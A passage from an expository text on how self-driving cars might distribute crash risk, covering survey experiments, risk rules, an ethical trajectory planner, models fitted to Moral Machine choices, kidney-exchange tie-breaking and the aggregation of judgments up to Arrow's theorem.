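| Frank and colleagues, second study | The passenger dies | A pedestrian dies | About three quarters stayed on course |

In the studies by Frank and colleagues, people mostly spared the pedestrian, whether the car was already heading for him or had to swerve to hit him. The car's default course made the largest difference among observers with thirty seconds to answer, of whom 38.1% sacrificed the pedestrian when the car was already heading for him and 29.1% when it had to swerve. Certainty alone doesn't explain why the default course mattered so little in these studies, because half of the participants in Krügel and Uhl's gamble also abandoned the default. A better explanation is that the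 swerve in Meder and colleagues' story endangers someone standing on the pavement, away from the traffic, whereas the swerve in Frank and colleagues' first study, where most people wanted the car to leave its course, killed only the car's passenger. Krügel and Uhl's participants had to consider five lives on the other side.

The even split in Krügel and Uhl's case is also ambiguous. Some participants may have compared five people with one and ignored the probabilities, while others may have disliked diverting a trolley into anyone, and these opposing responses could have produced the even split. The German experiment had no default option, because the software placed the car at a random starting point.

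The studies also differed in what they asked people. De Melo and colleagues recorded how people would program their own car, and Krügel and Uhl asked what should happen. Meder and colleagues asked which manoeuvre people preferred, but also how morally acceptable staying and swerving each were. The acceptability ratings are closer to what a programmer needs to find out whether people permit both.

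### The same decision after the crash

Most people will hear about a self-driving car's decision only after somebody has been hurt. *Outcome bias* is the tendency to judge a decision worse because it turned out badly, and *hindsight bias* is the tendency to think afterwards that the result was easier to foresee than it was. Either could make the public condemn a manoeuvre it would have approved in advance.

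In a second experiment, Meder and colleagues told 766 participants what the car had done and whether it had hit anyone. When the car had stayed in its lane, the outcome made no difference to people's views on how such a car should behave. When it had swerved, about 40% preferred swerving if it had hit no one, and fewer than 20% did if it had hit someone. Hindsight therefore made the default of staying in the lane less popular only when the car had swerved without hitting anyone.

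People can have good reason to change their minds after a crash. Suppose the risk of hitting the pedestrian is known, but there is no estimate for the bystander, and every probability from 0 to 100% seems equally likely. The average is 50%. If the car swerves and hits the bystander, the average rises to two thirds, and if it misses him, the average falls to one third. Either result teaches something to a person deciding what the next car should do. If the car had stayed in its lane, she would have learned nothing about the bystander's risk, and she already knew the pedestrian's. Reasonable learning could therefore produce the same lopsided pattern. It would not make the first car's decision any worse, because the result could not have been known in advance. If both probabilities were known from the start, a single collision would give no reason to revise either.

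A manufacturer has to choose the rule before any crash, so judgments that people make without knowing the outcome fit its decision better. Judgments made once the outcome is known still give it a reason to keep the car in its lane. In a thousand emergencies where staying carries a 50% risk of hitting the pedestrian and swerving a 20% risk of hitting the bystander, cars that always stay will hit about 500 people, and cars that always swerve will hit about 200. If the public reacts as these participants did, each of the 200 crashes will count against the decision to swerve, while the 500 will hardly affect anyone's opinion of staying.

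## Rules for distributing risk

In those thousand emergencies, the car endangered one person by staying and one by swerving, and swerving carried the smaller risk. Under nearly every rule based on risk, the car would swerve. The rules lead to different choices when one option endangers fewer people and the other is less dangerous for each of them. Moral philosophy offers limited help here, since Krügel finds that standard moral theories soon reach their limits when applied to risk.

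### Six rules and one case

A self-driving car can't stop in time for a cyclist ahead. If it stays in its lane and brakes, the cyclist has a 0.4 chance of dying. If it swerves, each of two pedestrians has a 0.25 chance. Write *p* for a person's chance of dying under an option and *N* for the number of people who die. Apart from the default rule, each rule picks the option with the lower figure:

| Rule | What the car minimises | Staying | Swerving | Result |
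|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewest expected deaths | The sum of everyone's *p* | 0.4 | 0.5 | Stay |
| Lowest highest individual risk | The largest *p* | 0.4 | 0.25 | Swerve |
| Lowest chance of any death, if the pedestrians' fates are independent | Pr(*N* ≥ 1) | 0.4 | 0.4375 | Stay |
| Lowest chance of any death, if they share one fate | Pr(*N* ≥ 1) | 0.4 | 0.25 | Swerve |
| Smallest worst-case toll | The largest possible *N* | 1 | 2 | Stay |
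| Equal risk | The sum of the differences in *p* between every two people | 0.8 | 0.5 | Swerve |
| Stay with the default | Nothing | – | – | Stay |

The chance that anyone dies depends on whether the pedestrians' outcomes are independent. If they are, both pedestrians survive with probability 0.75 × 0.75, so the chance of at least one death is 1 − 0.5625 = 0.4375. If the pedestrians are walking arm in arm, so that either both die or neither does, the chance is 0.25. In both cases, each pedestrian's risk is 0.25 and the expected number of deaths is 0.5.

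The simplest defence of minimising expected deaths is that fewer people die. Over a thousand such emergencies, cars that stay will kill about 400 people, compared with about 500 for cars that swerve. But the cyclist can complain that he bears a larger risk than anyone would if the car swerved. Minimising the highest individual risk would meet this objection, but it takes no account of how many other people are put in danger. Under that rule, a car would expose a thousand pedestrians to a 0.39 risk of death each, killing about 390 of them on average, rather than expose one cyclist to a risk of 0.4.

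Minimising the chance of any death gives the best chance that everyone survives, but it treats a crash that kills fifty people as no worse than one that kills a single person. Minimising the worst-case toll ignores probability, so it would let the cyclist die for certain rather than accept a one-in-a-million chance of killing both pedestrians.

A less obvious problem with the equal-risk rule is that its result can depend on whether the programmer includes people who are in no danger. Each safe onlooker adds 0.4 to the total for staying, because her risk differs from the cyclist's by that much, and 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5 to the total for swerving. With three onlookers the two options tie at 2.0, and with a fourth the rule favors staying. It is hard to see why someone in no danger should affect who is put at risk.

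In this case the default rule happens to give the same answer as minimising expected deaths. The two differ if the pedestrians are in the lane and the cyclist is at the side, with the same risks as before. The rules based on risk still protect the same people, so each now gives the opposite manoeuvre. Minimising expected deaths, for example, means swerving toward the cyclist. The default rule still gives "stay", which now endangers the pedestrians.

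A programmer could also apply the extra weight *w*, from the discussion of doing and allowing harm, to deaths caused by swerving. With the pedestrians in the lane, the car would then swerve only if *w* × 0.4 < 0.5. Any weight of 1.25 or more would keep it in its lane, so even a modest weight would make it behave in both versions as if it followed the default rule.

### When the car knows only a range

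Suppose the cyclist is back in the lane, and the car can establish only that his risk of dying if it stays is between 0.2 and 0.7. A programmer who uses a best estimate of 0.4, or the midpoint of 0.45, still has the car stay, because swerving would cause 0.5 expected deaths. A cautious programmer who assumes the worst case, 0.7, has it swerve.

But caution can also mean avoiding large mistakes. If the car stays and the true risk is 0.7, it causes 0.2 more expected deaths than if it had swerved. If it swerves and the true risk is 0.2, it causes 0.3 more than if it had stayed. Under the rule that decision theorists call minimax regret, which limits the largest possible mistake, the car should therefore stay. Telling a programmer to be cautious doesn't settle which of these calculations she should use.

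Assuming the worst also shifts protection from people whose risk the car can estimate well to people whose risk it can't. In the experiment by Meder and colleagues, the unknown risk was always the bystander's, so assuming the worst favoured staying in the lane, whereas here it favours leaving the lane.

### Judging beforehand or afterwards

A programmer can judge an option by the risk it gives each person beforehand or by its possible outcomes. She needs only each person's risk to find the highest individual risk. She also needs to know which deaths could happen together to find the chance of any death or the worst-case toll. Both approaches give the same expected number of deaths. For the two pedestrians, that number is 0.5, whether she adds their risks or averages the number of deaths over the possible outcomes, weighted by probability.

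Partial aggregation counts a claim only if it is serious enough compared with the strongest claim against it, and it can give different answers. Kneer and Viehoff report the objection that partial aggregation violates plausible principles of rational choice in cases involving risk, more than two options or mixed groups. They cite Halstead, Tomlin and Horton for these criticisms, and Voorhoeve, Tadros, Rüger and Mann for detailed replies.

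The conflict is easiest to see with the strengths used earlier: 100 for a death, 60 for paraplegia, 2 for a mild harm, and a threshold of one tenth. Suppose a manufacturer can choose between two settings for its cars. One will certainly leave a particular person paraplegic. The other will kill exactly one of 1,000 people, each equally likely to be the victim.

If claims are judged beforehand, each of the thousand people has a claim of only 100 ÷ 1,000 = 0.1. A claim needs a strength of 6 to count against paraplegia, so none of theirs counts and the manufacturer should prevent the paraplegia. If claims are judged afterwards, whoever died has a claim of 100, which outweighs the claim of 60 for paraplegia, so the manufacturer should prevent the death. Judging beforehand therefore allows a death that is certain to happen in order to prevent a lesser injury, only because nobody knows yet who will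 die.

Judging afterwards causes a problem in a different case. Suppose one setting mildly injures each of 1,000 people, and the other again kills exactly one of the same 1,000 at random. Each person would do better to accept the risk of death, since its expected harm is 0.1 and the injury's is 2, so nobody has a reason to object beforehand. But afterwards, one person's death is compared with mild injuries, which are too slight to count against it. The manufacturer would therefore have to injure all 1,000 people, although every one of them would rather have taken the risk.

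| Choice | Partial aggregation, judged beforehand | Partial aggregation, judged afterwards | Full aggregation |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person's paraplegia, or one death among 1,000 others | Prevent the paraplegia | Prevent the death | Prevent the death |
| 1,000 mild injuries, or one death among the same people | Prevent the injuries | Prevent the death | Prevent the injuries |

Full aggregation arguably gives the better answer in both cases, though it still implies that enough migraines outweigh a life. The dispute matters for cars because traffic spreads small risks over many people. If each car ignores a one-in-a-thousand risk of death as too slight to count, a thousand cars will together kill about one person.

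### A planner that combines several rules

Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022), in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, describe software that combines several of these rules. A trajectory planner is the part of a car's software that chooses its path and speed for the next moments. Geisslinger (2024), in *An Ethical and Risk-aware Framework for Motion Planning of Autonomous Vehicles*, his dissertation, explains the planner more fully. It repeats four steps ten times a second:

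1. It generates many possible trajectories for the next two seconds and estimates the risk to each road user on each of them.
2. It sorts the trajectories into four classes: physically impossible, leading to a predicted collision, exceeding a *maximum acceptable risk*, and valid.
3. It calculates a cost for every trajectory in the best class that isn't empty.
4. The car starts along the cheapest trajectory, and the planner begins again.

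The risk to a road user is the probability of a collision multiplied by the harm it would do. To estimate the probability, a neural network predicts where other road users will go and how uncertain each prediction is. The planner doesn't yet account for other errors, such as failing to detect a pedestrian or misjudging where she is.

The harm depends mainly on how abruptly the crash changes a person's velocity. For road user A in a collision with B,

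change in A's velocity = [mass of B ÷ (mass of A + mass of B)] × relative speed.

If a car of 1,500 kg hits a standing pedestrian of 75 kg at 50 km/h, the pedestrian's velocity changes by about 48 km/h and the car's by about 2 km/h. Geisslinger and colleagues convert this change into harm with the formula

harm = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(*c*₀ − *c*₁ × change in velocity − *c*ₐ)),

where *c*ₐ depends on which part of a vehicle is hit. They fitted the constants to American accident records, separately for people inside vehicles and for those on foot or on bicycles. The harm figure is the probability that the crash causes at least a serious injury, so the planner counts expected serious injuries rather than expected deaths. Geisslinger and colleagues deliberately left open whether death is worse than a lifelong disability.

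The planner then gives each trajectory a cost for risk. Write *R* for a person's risk and *n* for the number of risks on the list:

risk cost = *w*B × average *R* + *w*E × average difference in *R* + *w*M × (greatest harm)^γ − (*w*B ÷ *n*) × sum of *r* × *R*.

The "Bayes" term is the average risk, and minimising it minimises expected harm. The "equality" term is the average difference between each pair of risks. The "maximin" term uses the most severe possible injury, however unlikely, so it differs from minimising the highest individual risk. The last term gives less weight to risks to people who are responsible for the danger. Their responsibility *r* ranges from 0 to just under 1 and depends on factors such as whether they broke a traffic rule. Drivers of motor vehicles always carry a small amount of responsibility because their vehicles bring more danger into traffic.

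Geisslinger defends combining the principles by citing cases in which a single one leads to an odd choice. Under the equality principle alone, a machine would choose certain harm of the greatest possible severity to two people over a 10% chance of a slight injury to one of them, because both people would then face the same harm. Adding the Bayes term is supposed to prevent such results, but whether it does depends on the weights.

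Suppose the list contains only a passenger's risk and a truck driver's, and the truck driver's is lower. Compare two trajectories that differ only in that one of them raises the truck driver's risk by an amount *d*. The more dangerous trajectory changes the cost by

*d* × [*w*B × (1 − *r*) ÷ 2 − *w*E].

If *w*B and *w*E are equal, this is always negative, so the planner prefers to endanger the truck driver even though nobody benefits. Geisslinger and colleagues kept *r* below 1 so that the planner would never increase a responsible person's risk without benefit. The formula doesn't guarantee this, because it counts bringing the truck driver's risk closer to the passenger's as an improvement in equality.

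### Where the numbers come from

Geisslinger and colleagues weighted the terms equally in their 2022 tests, as an example. They thought that the real weights should come from a social consensus, and might differ between countries or even individuals. For the dissertation, Geisslinger ran an online survey to estimate *w*B, *w*E and *w*M. Participants answered nine questions about two unnamed people, without learning which of them they might be. This follows John Rawls's idea that people choose fairer principles if they don't know their own position. One question offered these options:

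| | Person 1 | Person 2 | Average risk | Difference in risk | Greatest harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Option A | 80% chance of a harm of 0.6 | No risk | 0.24 | 0.48 | 0.6 |
| Option B | 70% chance of a harm of 0.4 | 20% chance of a harm of 1.0 | 0.24 | 0.08 | 1.0 |

The average risk is the same in both options. Option B is more equal by 0.4, and option A is better by 0.4 at avoiding the greatest harm, so someone who chooses A puts more weight on avoiding the greatest harm than on equality. After a participant makes nine such choices, a program finds the weights that best fit their answers.

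Geisslinger kept 247 of 273 participants, excluding anyone who had answered a question in under two seconds. The average weights were 53.5% for the Bayes term, 34.7% for maximin and 11.7% for equality. Some set of weights fitted all nine answers for 80.6% of participants, compared with about 7% expected from random answers. This is good evidence that the three principles describe how people answered these questions, but not that other principles are unimportant to them, because Geisslinger built the questions from these three.

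Most participants were German and about 80% were men, and Geisslinger doesn't claim they represent the public. He also points out that an average is a compromise rather than a consensus that everyone can accept. In future he would ask people whether they could agree to a given setting even if they prefer another, which would come closer to asking what is permissible.

The choice of weights can determine whether the planner swerves in the cyclist case. This calculation ignores responsibility and treats each chance of death as a risk with a harm of 1, which makes the maximin term the same for both options. Staying has an average risk of 0.133 and an average difference of 0.267, while both figures are 0.167 for swerving. The planner would swerve with equal weights but stay with the survey's weights.

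That calculation leaves out the car's passengers. In Geisslinger's version of the equality term, every possible collision adds a risk for each side. The passengers are in almost no danger from hitting a cyclist or a pedestrian, so including them adds three risks close to zero, with the same effect as the three onlookers above. The two options then tie on equality, and the planner stays in its lane whichever set of weights it uses. Whether the passengers' risks are counted therefore determines whether the choice of weights matters in this case.

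The survey weights also don't transfer directly to traffic. In the survey, probabilities were often 50% or more, so all the terms were of similar size. In traffic, collisions are unlikely and risks are tiny, but the maximin term ignores probability and would dominate the others. Geisslinger therefore raises the greatest harm to a power γ, chosen to bring the term into a similar range, which changes what a 34.7% weight on maximin means.

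Of everything in the planner, only the three weights come from an experiment on people's moral judgments:

| Part of the planner | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| Probability of a collision | A neural network's predictions |
| Harm | Accident records |
| Ignoring age and sex | Laws and ethics guidelines |
| The list of principles | The designers, after an EU expert group advised combining several |
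| Adding up the terms | The designers, following common engineering practice |
| *w*B, *w*E and *w*M | Equal in 2022, from the survey in 2024 |
| γ | Geisslinger's adjustment |
| Amounts of responsibility | Left open |
| Maximum acceptable risk | Left open, with trial values in the tests |

Geisslinger rejects random choice, although many people in the experiments favoured it, because the car would sometimes take a trajectory that the planner had rated worse. The planner also has no default rule of staying in lane. In ordinary driving, a penalty for straying from the planned route pulls the car back toward its lane. But if every trajectory exceeds the maximum acceptable risk, only the risk cost counts, so the penalty no longer applies in the emergencies where many participants wanted the car to stay in its lane.

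### What the simulations found

Geisslinger tested the planner in 2,000 simulated traffic scenarios, some recorded on real roads and others designed to be dangerous. He compared the survey's weights with planners that used a single principle, a "selfish" planner that minimised only its own car's risk, and a baseline that ignored risk. The table gives the total harm from all simulated accidents, with pedestrians and cyclists included among the other road users:

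| Planner | Own car | Other road users | Pedestrians and cyclists | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayes only | 9.32 | 5.58 | 1.58 | 14.90 |
| Equality only | 14.74 | 5.50 | 0.89 | 20.24 |
| Maximin only | 16.26 | 11.65 | 5.10 | 27.91 |
| Survey's weights | 9.48 | 5.73 | 1.50 | 15.21 |
| Selfish | 8.97 | 6.57 | 3.41 | 15.54 |
| Baseline | 12.30 | 16.38 | 7.75 | 28.68 |

The planner using the survey's weights caused less than half as much harm to pedestrians and cyclists as the selfish planner, and slightly more to the car's own passengers. Total harm hardly changed, so the weights mainly shifted harm from one group to another. The earlier test with equal weights had given a similar result.

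Most of this benefit came from counting everyone's risk. The Bayes term alone protected pedestrians and cyclists almost as well and caused slightly less harm overall. The maximin term alone caused more than three times as much harm to pedestrians and cyclists as the Bayes term, even though it should protect them. It ignores probability, so a planner using it will accept a likely moderate injury to avoid a severe one that would almost never happen.

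These figures are rough. The totals come from a small number of accidents, and the scenarios are much harder than normal driving. In a 2023 competition with scenarios from the same collection, the winning programs solved only 36% and 50% of them in the two rounds. The other vehicles also followed fixed paths and never reacted to the car, so Geisslinger couldn't test the responsibility term.

The maximum acceptable risk had a larger effect on total harm than the choice between the Bayes term, the survey's weights and selfishness. In one example, a car overtook a slow scooter despite heavy oncoming traffic, but stayed behind it when the limit was one in ten million. Over the 2,000 scenarios, a limit of one in 100,000 reduced total harm from 15.21 to 12.00. A stricter limit of one in a million raised it to 12.73, possibly because vehicles that don't react will run into a car that slows down.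 The survey didn't cover this limit, so it has no basis in people's judgments.

The results also bear on a legal argument for judging risks beforehand. German constitutional law forbids sacrificing innocent people to save others. Geisslinger explains that a manufacturer might still program cars to minimise casualties, because nobody yet knows who the victims will be, provided the program reduces every road user's risk equally. He considers this condition met. In his simulations, however, the survey's weights reduced harm by 23% for the car's passengers and by 81% for pedestrians and cyclists, compared with the baseline. The passengers also suffered more harm than under the selfish planner.

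### Criticism and later planners

Kirchmair and Paulo (2023) responded to the planner in *Taking ethics seriously in AV trajectory planning algorithms*, published in the same journal, *Nature Machine Intelligence*. They cite both sides of an older dispute in medical ethics. Tom Beauchamp and James Childress hold that doctors should balance several principles, such as doing good and respecting a patient's wishes. Bernard Gert and his colleagues objected that a doctor who has only a list of principles still doesn't know what to do when they conflict.

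The planner is open to a version of Gert's objection. Its formula resolves every conflict in the sense that it always returns a trajectory, but the result depends on the weights, and the principles give no reason to choose one set of weights over another. Geisslinger's general defence is that ethical theories aim at final, consistent answers while engineers try to improve on what exists, and he offers the planner as a first suggestion. This is a reasonable answer to someone who demands a complete moral theory, but a weaker one to someone who asks why equality should count for 11.7% rather than 30%.

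Later work has extended the planner or looked for alternatives to comparing risk. *Ethical Decision-making for Autonomous Driving based on LSTM Trajectory Prediction Network* (2023) still assigns each road user a risk and chooses the trajectory with the lowest cost, but tries to improve the underlying predictions. Better predictions would make the risk estimates more accurate, but they can't determine how to weigh one person's risk against another's.

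*A Framework for Human-Reason-Aligned Trajectory Evaluation in Automated Vehicles* (2025) instead evaluates trajectories in everyday driving by how well they fit human reasons. It draws on the idea of meaningful human control, which holds that an automated system should respond to people's reasons for wanting it to act in a certain way. For example, a cyclist has a reason to want more room, and a passenger stuck behind her has a reason to want to overtake. Such reasons cover more of ordinary driving than the risk of injury does, but a designer would still have to decide how much weight to give the passenger's hurry against the cyclist's comfort.

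## Fitting one rule to many judgments

Geisslinger chose three principles himself and used a survey only to set their weights. Other researchers collect many more choices and use a statistical model to estimate how much each feature of a dilemma matters to people. This produces a single formula that can compare any two options, including pairs that no participant saw.

### From choices to weights

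The basic method has five steps:

1. Describe each option by a list of features, such as how many children survive and whether the car has to swerve.
2. Assume that each person gives an option a score, which is a weighted sum of its features.
3. Turn the difference between two scores into a probability that the person will choose one option over the other.
4. Find the weights that best fit the person's answers.
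5. Combine the weights of different people.

Suppose that a car can stay in its lane and kill a child who is crossing on red, or swerve and kill two adults. With invented weights for one participant, the scores are:

| Feature | Weight | Staying | Swerving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults spared | 0.8 | 2 | 0 |
| Children spared | 1.2 | 0 | 1 |
| The people spared were crossing on red | −0.6 | No | Yes |
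| The car swerves | −0.2 | No | Yes |
| Score | | 1.6 | 0.4 |

The usual formula for the third step is the logistic one:

Pr(swerve) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(score of swerving − score of staying)).

Here the difference is −1.2, so the participant has a 23% chance of choosing to swerve. Equal scores give a 50% chance, a difference of 1 gives 73%, and a difference of 3 gives 95%. The formula gives a probability because people are not perfectly consistent and the list of features always leaves something out.

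In the fourth step, a computer looks for the weights under which the person's answers are most probable. If she saw only pairs of one child and one adult and spared the child 15 times out of 20, her odds of sparing the child are three to one. The best estimate is that a child's weight exceeds an adult's by the natural logarithm of 3, or about 1.1.

This difference shows how predictable her answers are, not how much more she values the child. Someone who is sure that a child's life matters only slightly more than an adult's might spare the child every time.

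### A vote among 1.3 million models

Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017) were the first to use answers from the Moral Machine in this way, in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*. They used 18,254,285 choices from 1,303,778 people to estimate a separate set of weights for each participant. They described each group of potential victims by 23 features, including the number of each type of character. They used a formula based on the bell curve instead of the logistic formula, though the two behave much the same.

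A car in an emergency has no time to run 1.3 million models, so Noothigattu and colleagues averaged the models' weights in advance. The car scores each available option with the average weights and picks the one with the highest score. The researchers intended this method only for dilemmas that the car can't avoid and the law doesn't resolve.

The system uses voting by treating the averaged model as a description of an electorate, in which each ranking of the options has a certain share of voters. The option with the highest average score then provably wins, or at least ties, under any voting rule that treats voters alike, treats options alike and never penalises an option for gaining support. Many common voting rules meet these conditions, so it doesn't matter which of them the programmer prefers. However, the rules agree because the averaging gives all the imaginary voters the same underlying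 scores. These voters differ only by random variation, so the proof doesn't cover an electorate whose members have different values.

Noothigattu and colleagues checked how much the averaging distorts by comparing the system's choices with a vote among the individual models. The two agreed in 98.2% of test cases with two options and 95.1% of those with ten. These figures measure how well one model summarises 1.3 million others, but not how well any of those models matches the person it stands for, which the team couldn't test on the real data.

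The match may not be close, because each participant made only about 14 choices, and many different sets of 23 weights will usually fit 14 choices perfectly. In simulations with ten features and voters whose true weights were known, the estimated weights led to the right winner 84.3% of the time after 30 choices per voter and 92.4% after 100. Noothigattu and colleagues expect much of the error to cancel out across so many people. They also admit that sex and profession may not belong among the features, and that the data lack "probabilities and degrees of harm".

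### Simple models and neural networks

Kim, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2018), in *A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making*, dealt with the shortage of answers by assuming that people in a group resemble one another. In their model, each person's weights vary around the average of a group, such as a country. If someone has given only a few answers, the model relies heavily on the group. It also estimates which weights tend to occur together, so that someone who values infants highly, for instance, probably values pregnant women highly too.

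Kim and colleagues tested the model on groups of up to 128 people, using eight answers from each person to predict the remaining five. Its predictions improved as the group grew, while those of a model that treated each person separately did not. In another sample of 1,727 Americans, people took longest on dilemmas where the model gave each option a probability close to 50%. This supports the idea that people compare something like scores, since close scores should make a choice harder. Kim and colleagues left open how to combine the individual models into one decision.

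A weighted sum may still be too simple, however well someone estimates the weights. Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths (2019), in *Using Machine Learning to Guide Cognitive Modeling*, tested this against a neural network, a flexible model that can discover for itself how features interact. They used 12,478,340 choices in which an empty car had to hit one of two groups of pedestrians, and held back a fifth of them for testing:

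| Model | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| Every character has the same weight | 57.1% |
| One weight for people and another for animals | 63.0% |
| A separate weight for each type of character | 73.2% |
| The same, plus penalties for swerving and for crossing illegally | 76.3% |
| The same, plus six features for what the dilemma is about | 77.1% |
| Neural network | 77.4% |

All these models predict the same answer for everyone who sees a given dilemma, so none can come close to 100% accuracy when people disagree. If three quarters of participants spare the child, the best possible prediction is wrong for the other quarter. The neural network was only slightly more accurate than the simple models, which suggests that a simple formula loses little accuracy. The network also needed more than 100,000 choices to outperform them, far more than most laboratories collect.

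The simple model made some large mistakes, though. When a pregnant woman was crossing illegally and a cat was crossing legally, 77.9% of participants saved the woman. The model with the two penalties predicted 41.1%, because the penalties for crossing illegally and for swerving outweighed the difference between a woman and a cat. The network predicted 79.7%. Agrawal and colleagues corrected such errors by adding features that identify the main contrast, such as whether people face animals or whether the two groups differ only in age.

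These six additions raised the accuracy to 77.1%, and they match the six contrasts that the website's designers had built their dilemmas around. Participants apparently noticed which contrast a dilemma was about and gave it extra weight. The value of sparing a child therefore depended on who else was in the dilemma, which a plain weighted sum can't represent. Real crashes aren't designed to illustrate a contrast, so it isn't clear that a car should use the extra weights at all.

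*Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization* (Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths, 2019), a longer study with 15,226,477 choices, also shows the danger of fitting the data too closely. In one dilemma, more than 99% of 649 participants apparently let a man, a woman, a girl and an executive die to save a dog and three cats. The simple model and the network both predicted the opposite, and the answers are probably a data error. Smoothing over many dilemmas removes such oddities, but it can also remove real exceptions, such as participants' weaker preference for people over animals when all the people are criminals.

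### Breaking ties in a kidney exchange

*Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values* (Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues, 2020) gave the survey weights a much smaller role. In a kidney exchange, patients whose willing donors are medically incompatible with them swap donors with other patients. Software searches for the set of swaps that allows the most transplants. When several sets tie, the software uses the weights to choose among them.

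The researchers first asked 100 people which facts about patients an allocation policy morally ought to consider and which it ought to ignore. Eighty answers favoured considering age and only ten opposed it, though the instructions had given age as an example. The researchers then made eight patient profiles by combining two ages (30 or 70), light or heavy drinking before diagnosis, and the presence or absence of skin cancer in remission. Another 289 people chose between the profiles in all 28 possible pairs.

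Freedman and colleagues estimated a score *p* for each profile with the Bradley–Terry model:

Pr(A chosen over B) = *p*A ÷ (*p*A + *p*B).

This is the logistic formula again, where each *p* is e raised to the earlier kind of score. The value of *p* was 1.00 for the healthy 30-year-old who seldom drank and 0.24 for the same patient with skin cancer in remission, so the model predicts that people would choose the first over the second 81% of the time. For the 70-year-old who drank heavily and had had cancer, *p* was 0.003.

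If the software added up these scores as though they measured the value of a transplant, it would save one patient of the first kind rather than four of the second. Nobody in the survey had made such a choice, because every question asked them to choose between two individual patients. Freedman and colleagues therefore maximized the number of transplants and used the scores only to break ties.

In simulations of five years of daily matching, about 62% of patients found a match whether or not the software used the scores. But with the scores, the most favoured patients found a match nearly twice as often as the least favoured. Nearly all of the difference was among patients whose own blood type, or whose donor's, made a match hard to find. Replacing the scores with evenly spaced numbers in the same order made hardly any difference, so the ranking alone is enough for this purpose, and there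 is no need to interpret the size of the scores.

Freedman and colleagues don't recommend using their results in a real exchange, which would need advice from doctors, patients and donors. Participants also had to guess at medical prospects, because the survey described a patient's cancer as in remission but gave no probability that it would return or that the transplant would succeed.

### What a weighted sum leaves out

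Neither the Moral Machine nor the kidney survey includes probabilities, so none of these systems can learn how people respond to them. The obvious remedy is to replace each number of deaths with the expected number. The trolley experiments by Krügel and Uhl allow a rough test of this.

When a trolley is certain to kill five people, 92% of participants would divert it to kill one instead. Under the logistic formula, this corresponds to a weight of about 0.61 per death. The same weight predicts that 71% would divert the trolley if the five have an even chance of escape, and 50% if it has only a 20% chance of hitting them. These predictions fit the gradual decline found in the experiment, and ordinary inconsistency in people's judgments would be enough to explain it.

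But the formula fails for small risks. It predicts that participants would split almost evenly when each road worker faced a 1% risk, but 90% put the single worker at risk. A formula based on the ratio of expected deaths rather than their difference would fit both results better, but it would no longer give each additional expected death the same weight.

A weighted sum also implies full aggregation, which most participants in the surveys about numbers rejected. Fitting the formula to Moral Machine data can't reveal this problem, because every victim in those scenarios dies and no group has more than five members.

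Wang (2025), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, raises a more general objection. A single score can only rank one option above another or declare a tie, but people sometimes find that neither option is better and that the two aren't equal. Philosophers call such options *incommensurable*. The usual test is to improve one option slightly. If the two were equal, the improvement should settle the choice, but someone torn between joining the resistance and caring for his mother may remain just as torn.

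The snakebite experiment may be another example. Most participants wanted a coin toss despite the husband's passing headache. They may have found the two women's claims incommensurable, or just thought the headache irrelevant. Either way, a weighted sum that gives the headache any weight can't reproduce their answer.

Software can leave some of these choices to people. Wang describes a study of liver transplants in which researchers simulated hundreds of allocation policies and recorded the number of deaths, the differences between regions and the distance organs travelled under each. They could discard any policy that was worse than another on all three measures, and they left the choice among the rest to policymakers. A hospital could do the same when it sets a policy. In an emergency, a car's software has to make the choice, but the manufacturer can discuss the trade-offs with people beforehand.

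### Averaging and voting

Combining people's judgments can go wrong even when the model of each person is accurate. Suppose three people score swerving relative to staying:

| Person | Score of swerving minus score of staying | Chance of choosing to swerve |
|---|---|---|
| Anna | −1 | 27% |
| Ben | −1 | 27% |
| Clara | +3 | 95% |
| Average | +0.33 | 49.7% |

The average score favours swerving, although two of the three people prefer staying. Someone might defend this by arguing that Clara cares more, and that a person with more at stake should sometimes count for more. But her +3 may just mean that she answers more consistently than the others. The average of their chances of choosing to swerve slightly favours staying, so the result depends on whether the programmer averages before or after applying the logistic formula.

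A programmer could instead rescale everyone's weights so that each person has the same total influence. This would stop consistent people from dominating, but would also discard any real difference in how strongly people feel about the whole subject.

Another method is to multiply people's scores instead of adding them. Moore, Choi and Levine (2024), in *Intuitions of Compromise*, compared the two methods by asking people to choose the best of three health proposals for three groups of equal size. In one example, the proposals reduce the cost of a medical visit by these amounts:

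| Proposal | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $51 | $1 | $1 | 53 | 51 |
| B | $1 | $101 | $101 | 203 | 10,201 |
| C | $51 | $51 | $51 | 153 | 132,651 |

Adding favours B, while multiplying favours C, because the product falls sharply when any group gets very little. Where the two methods disagreed, participants strongly preferred the proposal with the larger product. Moore and colleagues had asked them for the "best compromise", which may have encouraged them to look for a solution every group could accept.

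Multiplying scores requires a meaningful zero, and moral scores don't have one. If Anna, Ben and Clara each give staying a score of 4 and give swerving 3, 3 and 7, staying wins by 64 to 63. Adding 6 to every score keeps the differences the same, but swerving then wins by 1,053 to 1,000. In the health example, zero means that a group saves no money, but it is hard to say what zero would mean when every option kills someone.

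Voting avoids these problems because it uses only the order in which people rank the options. With more than two options it has a problem of its own. Suppose the three people rank three policies for cars:

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | Save the most people | Stay in lane | Draw lots |
| Ben | Stay in lane | Draw lots | Save the most people |
| Clara | Draw lots | Save the most people | Stay in lane |

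Anna and Clara prefer saving the most people to staying in lane. Anna and Ben prefer staying in lane to drawing lots, and Ben and Clara prefer drawing lots to saving the most people. The majority preferences therefore form a cycle, although each person's ranking is consistent. Whichever policy a manufacturer adopts, two of the three people prefer the same alternative. If they vote on two policies and then put the winner against the third, the third always wins, so whoever sets the order of the votes decides the outcome.

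### What Arrow's theorem implies

The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that this difficulty isn't peculiar to majority voting. He considered methods that turn any possible set of individual rankings into one complete and consistent ranking. With three or more options, no such method can meet all of these conditions:

- If everyone prefers one option to another, the combined ranking does too.
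- The combined order of two options depends only on how people order those two.
- There is no one person whose preferences always prevail.

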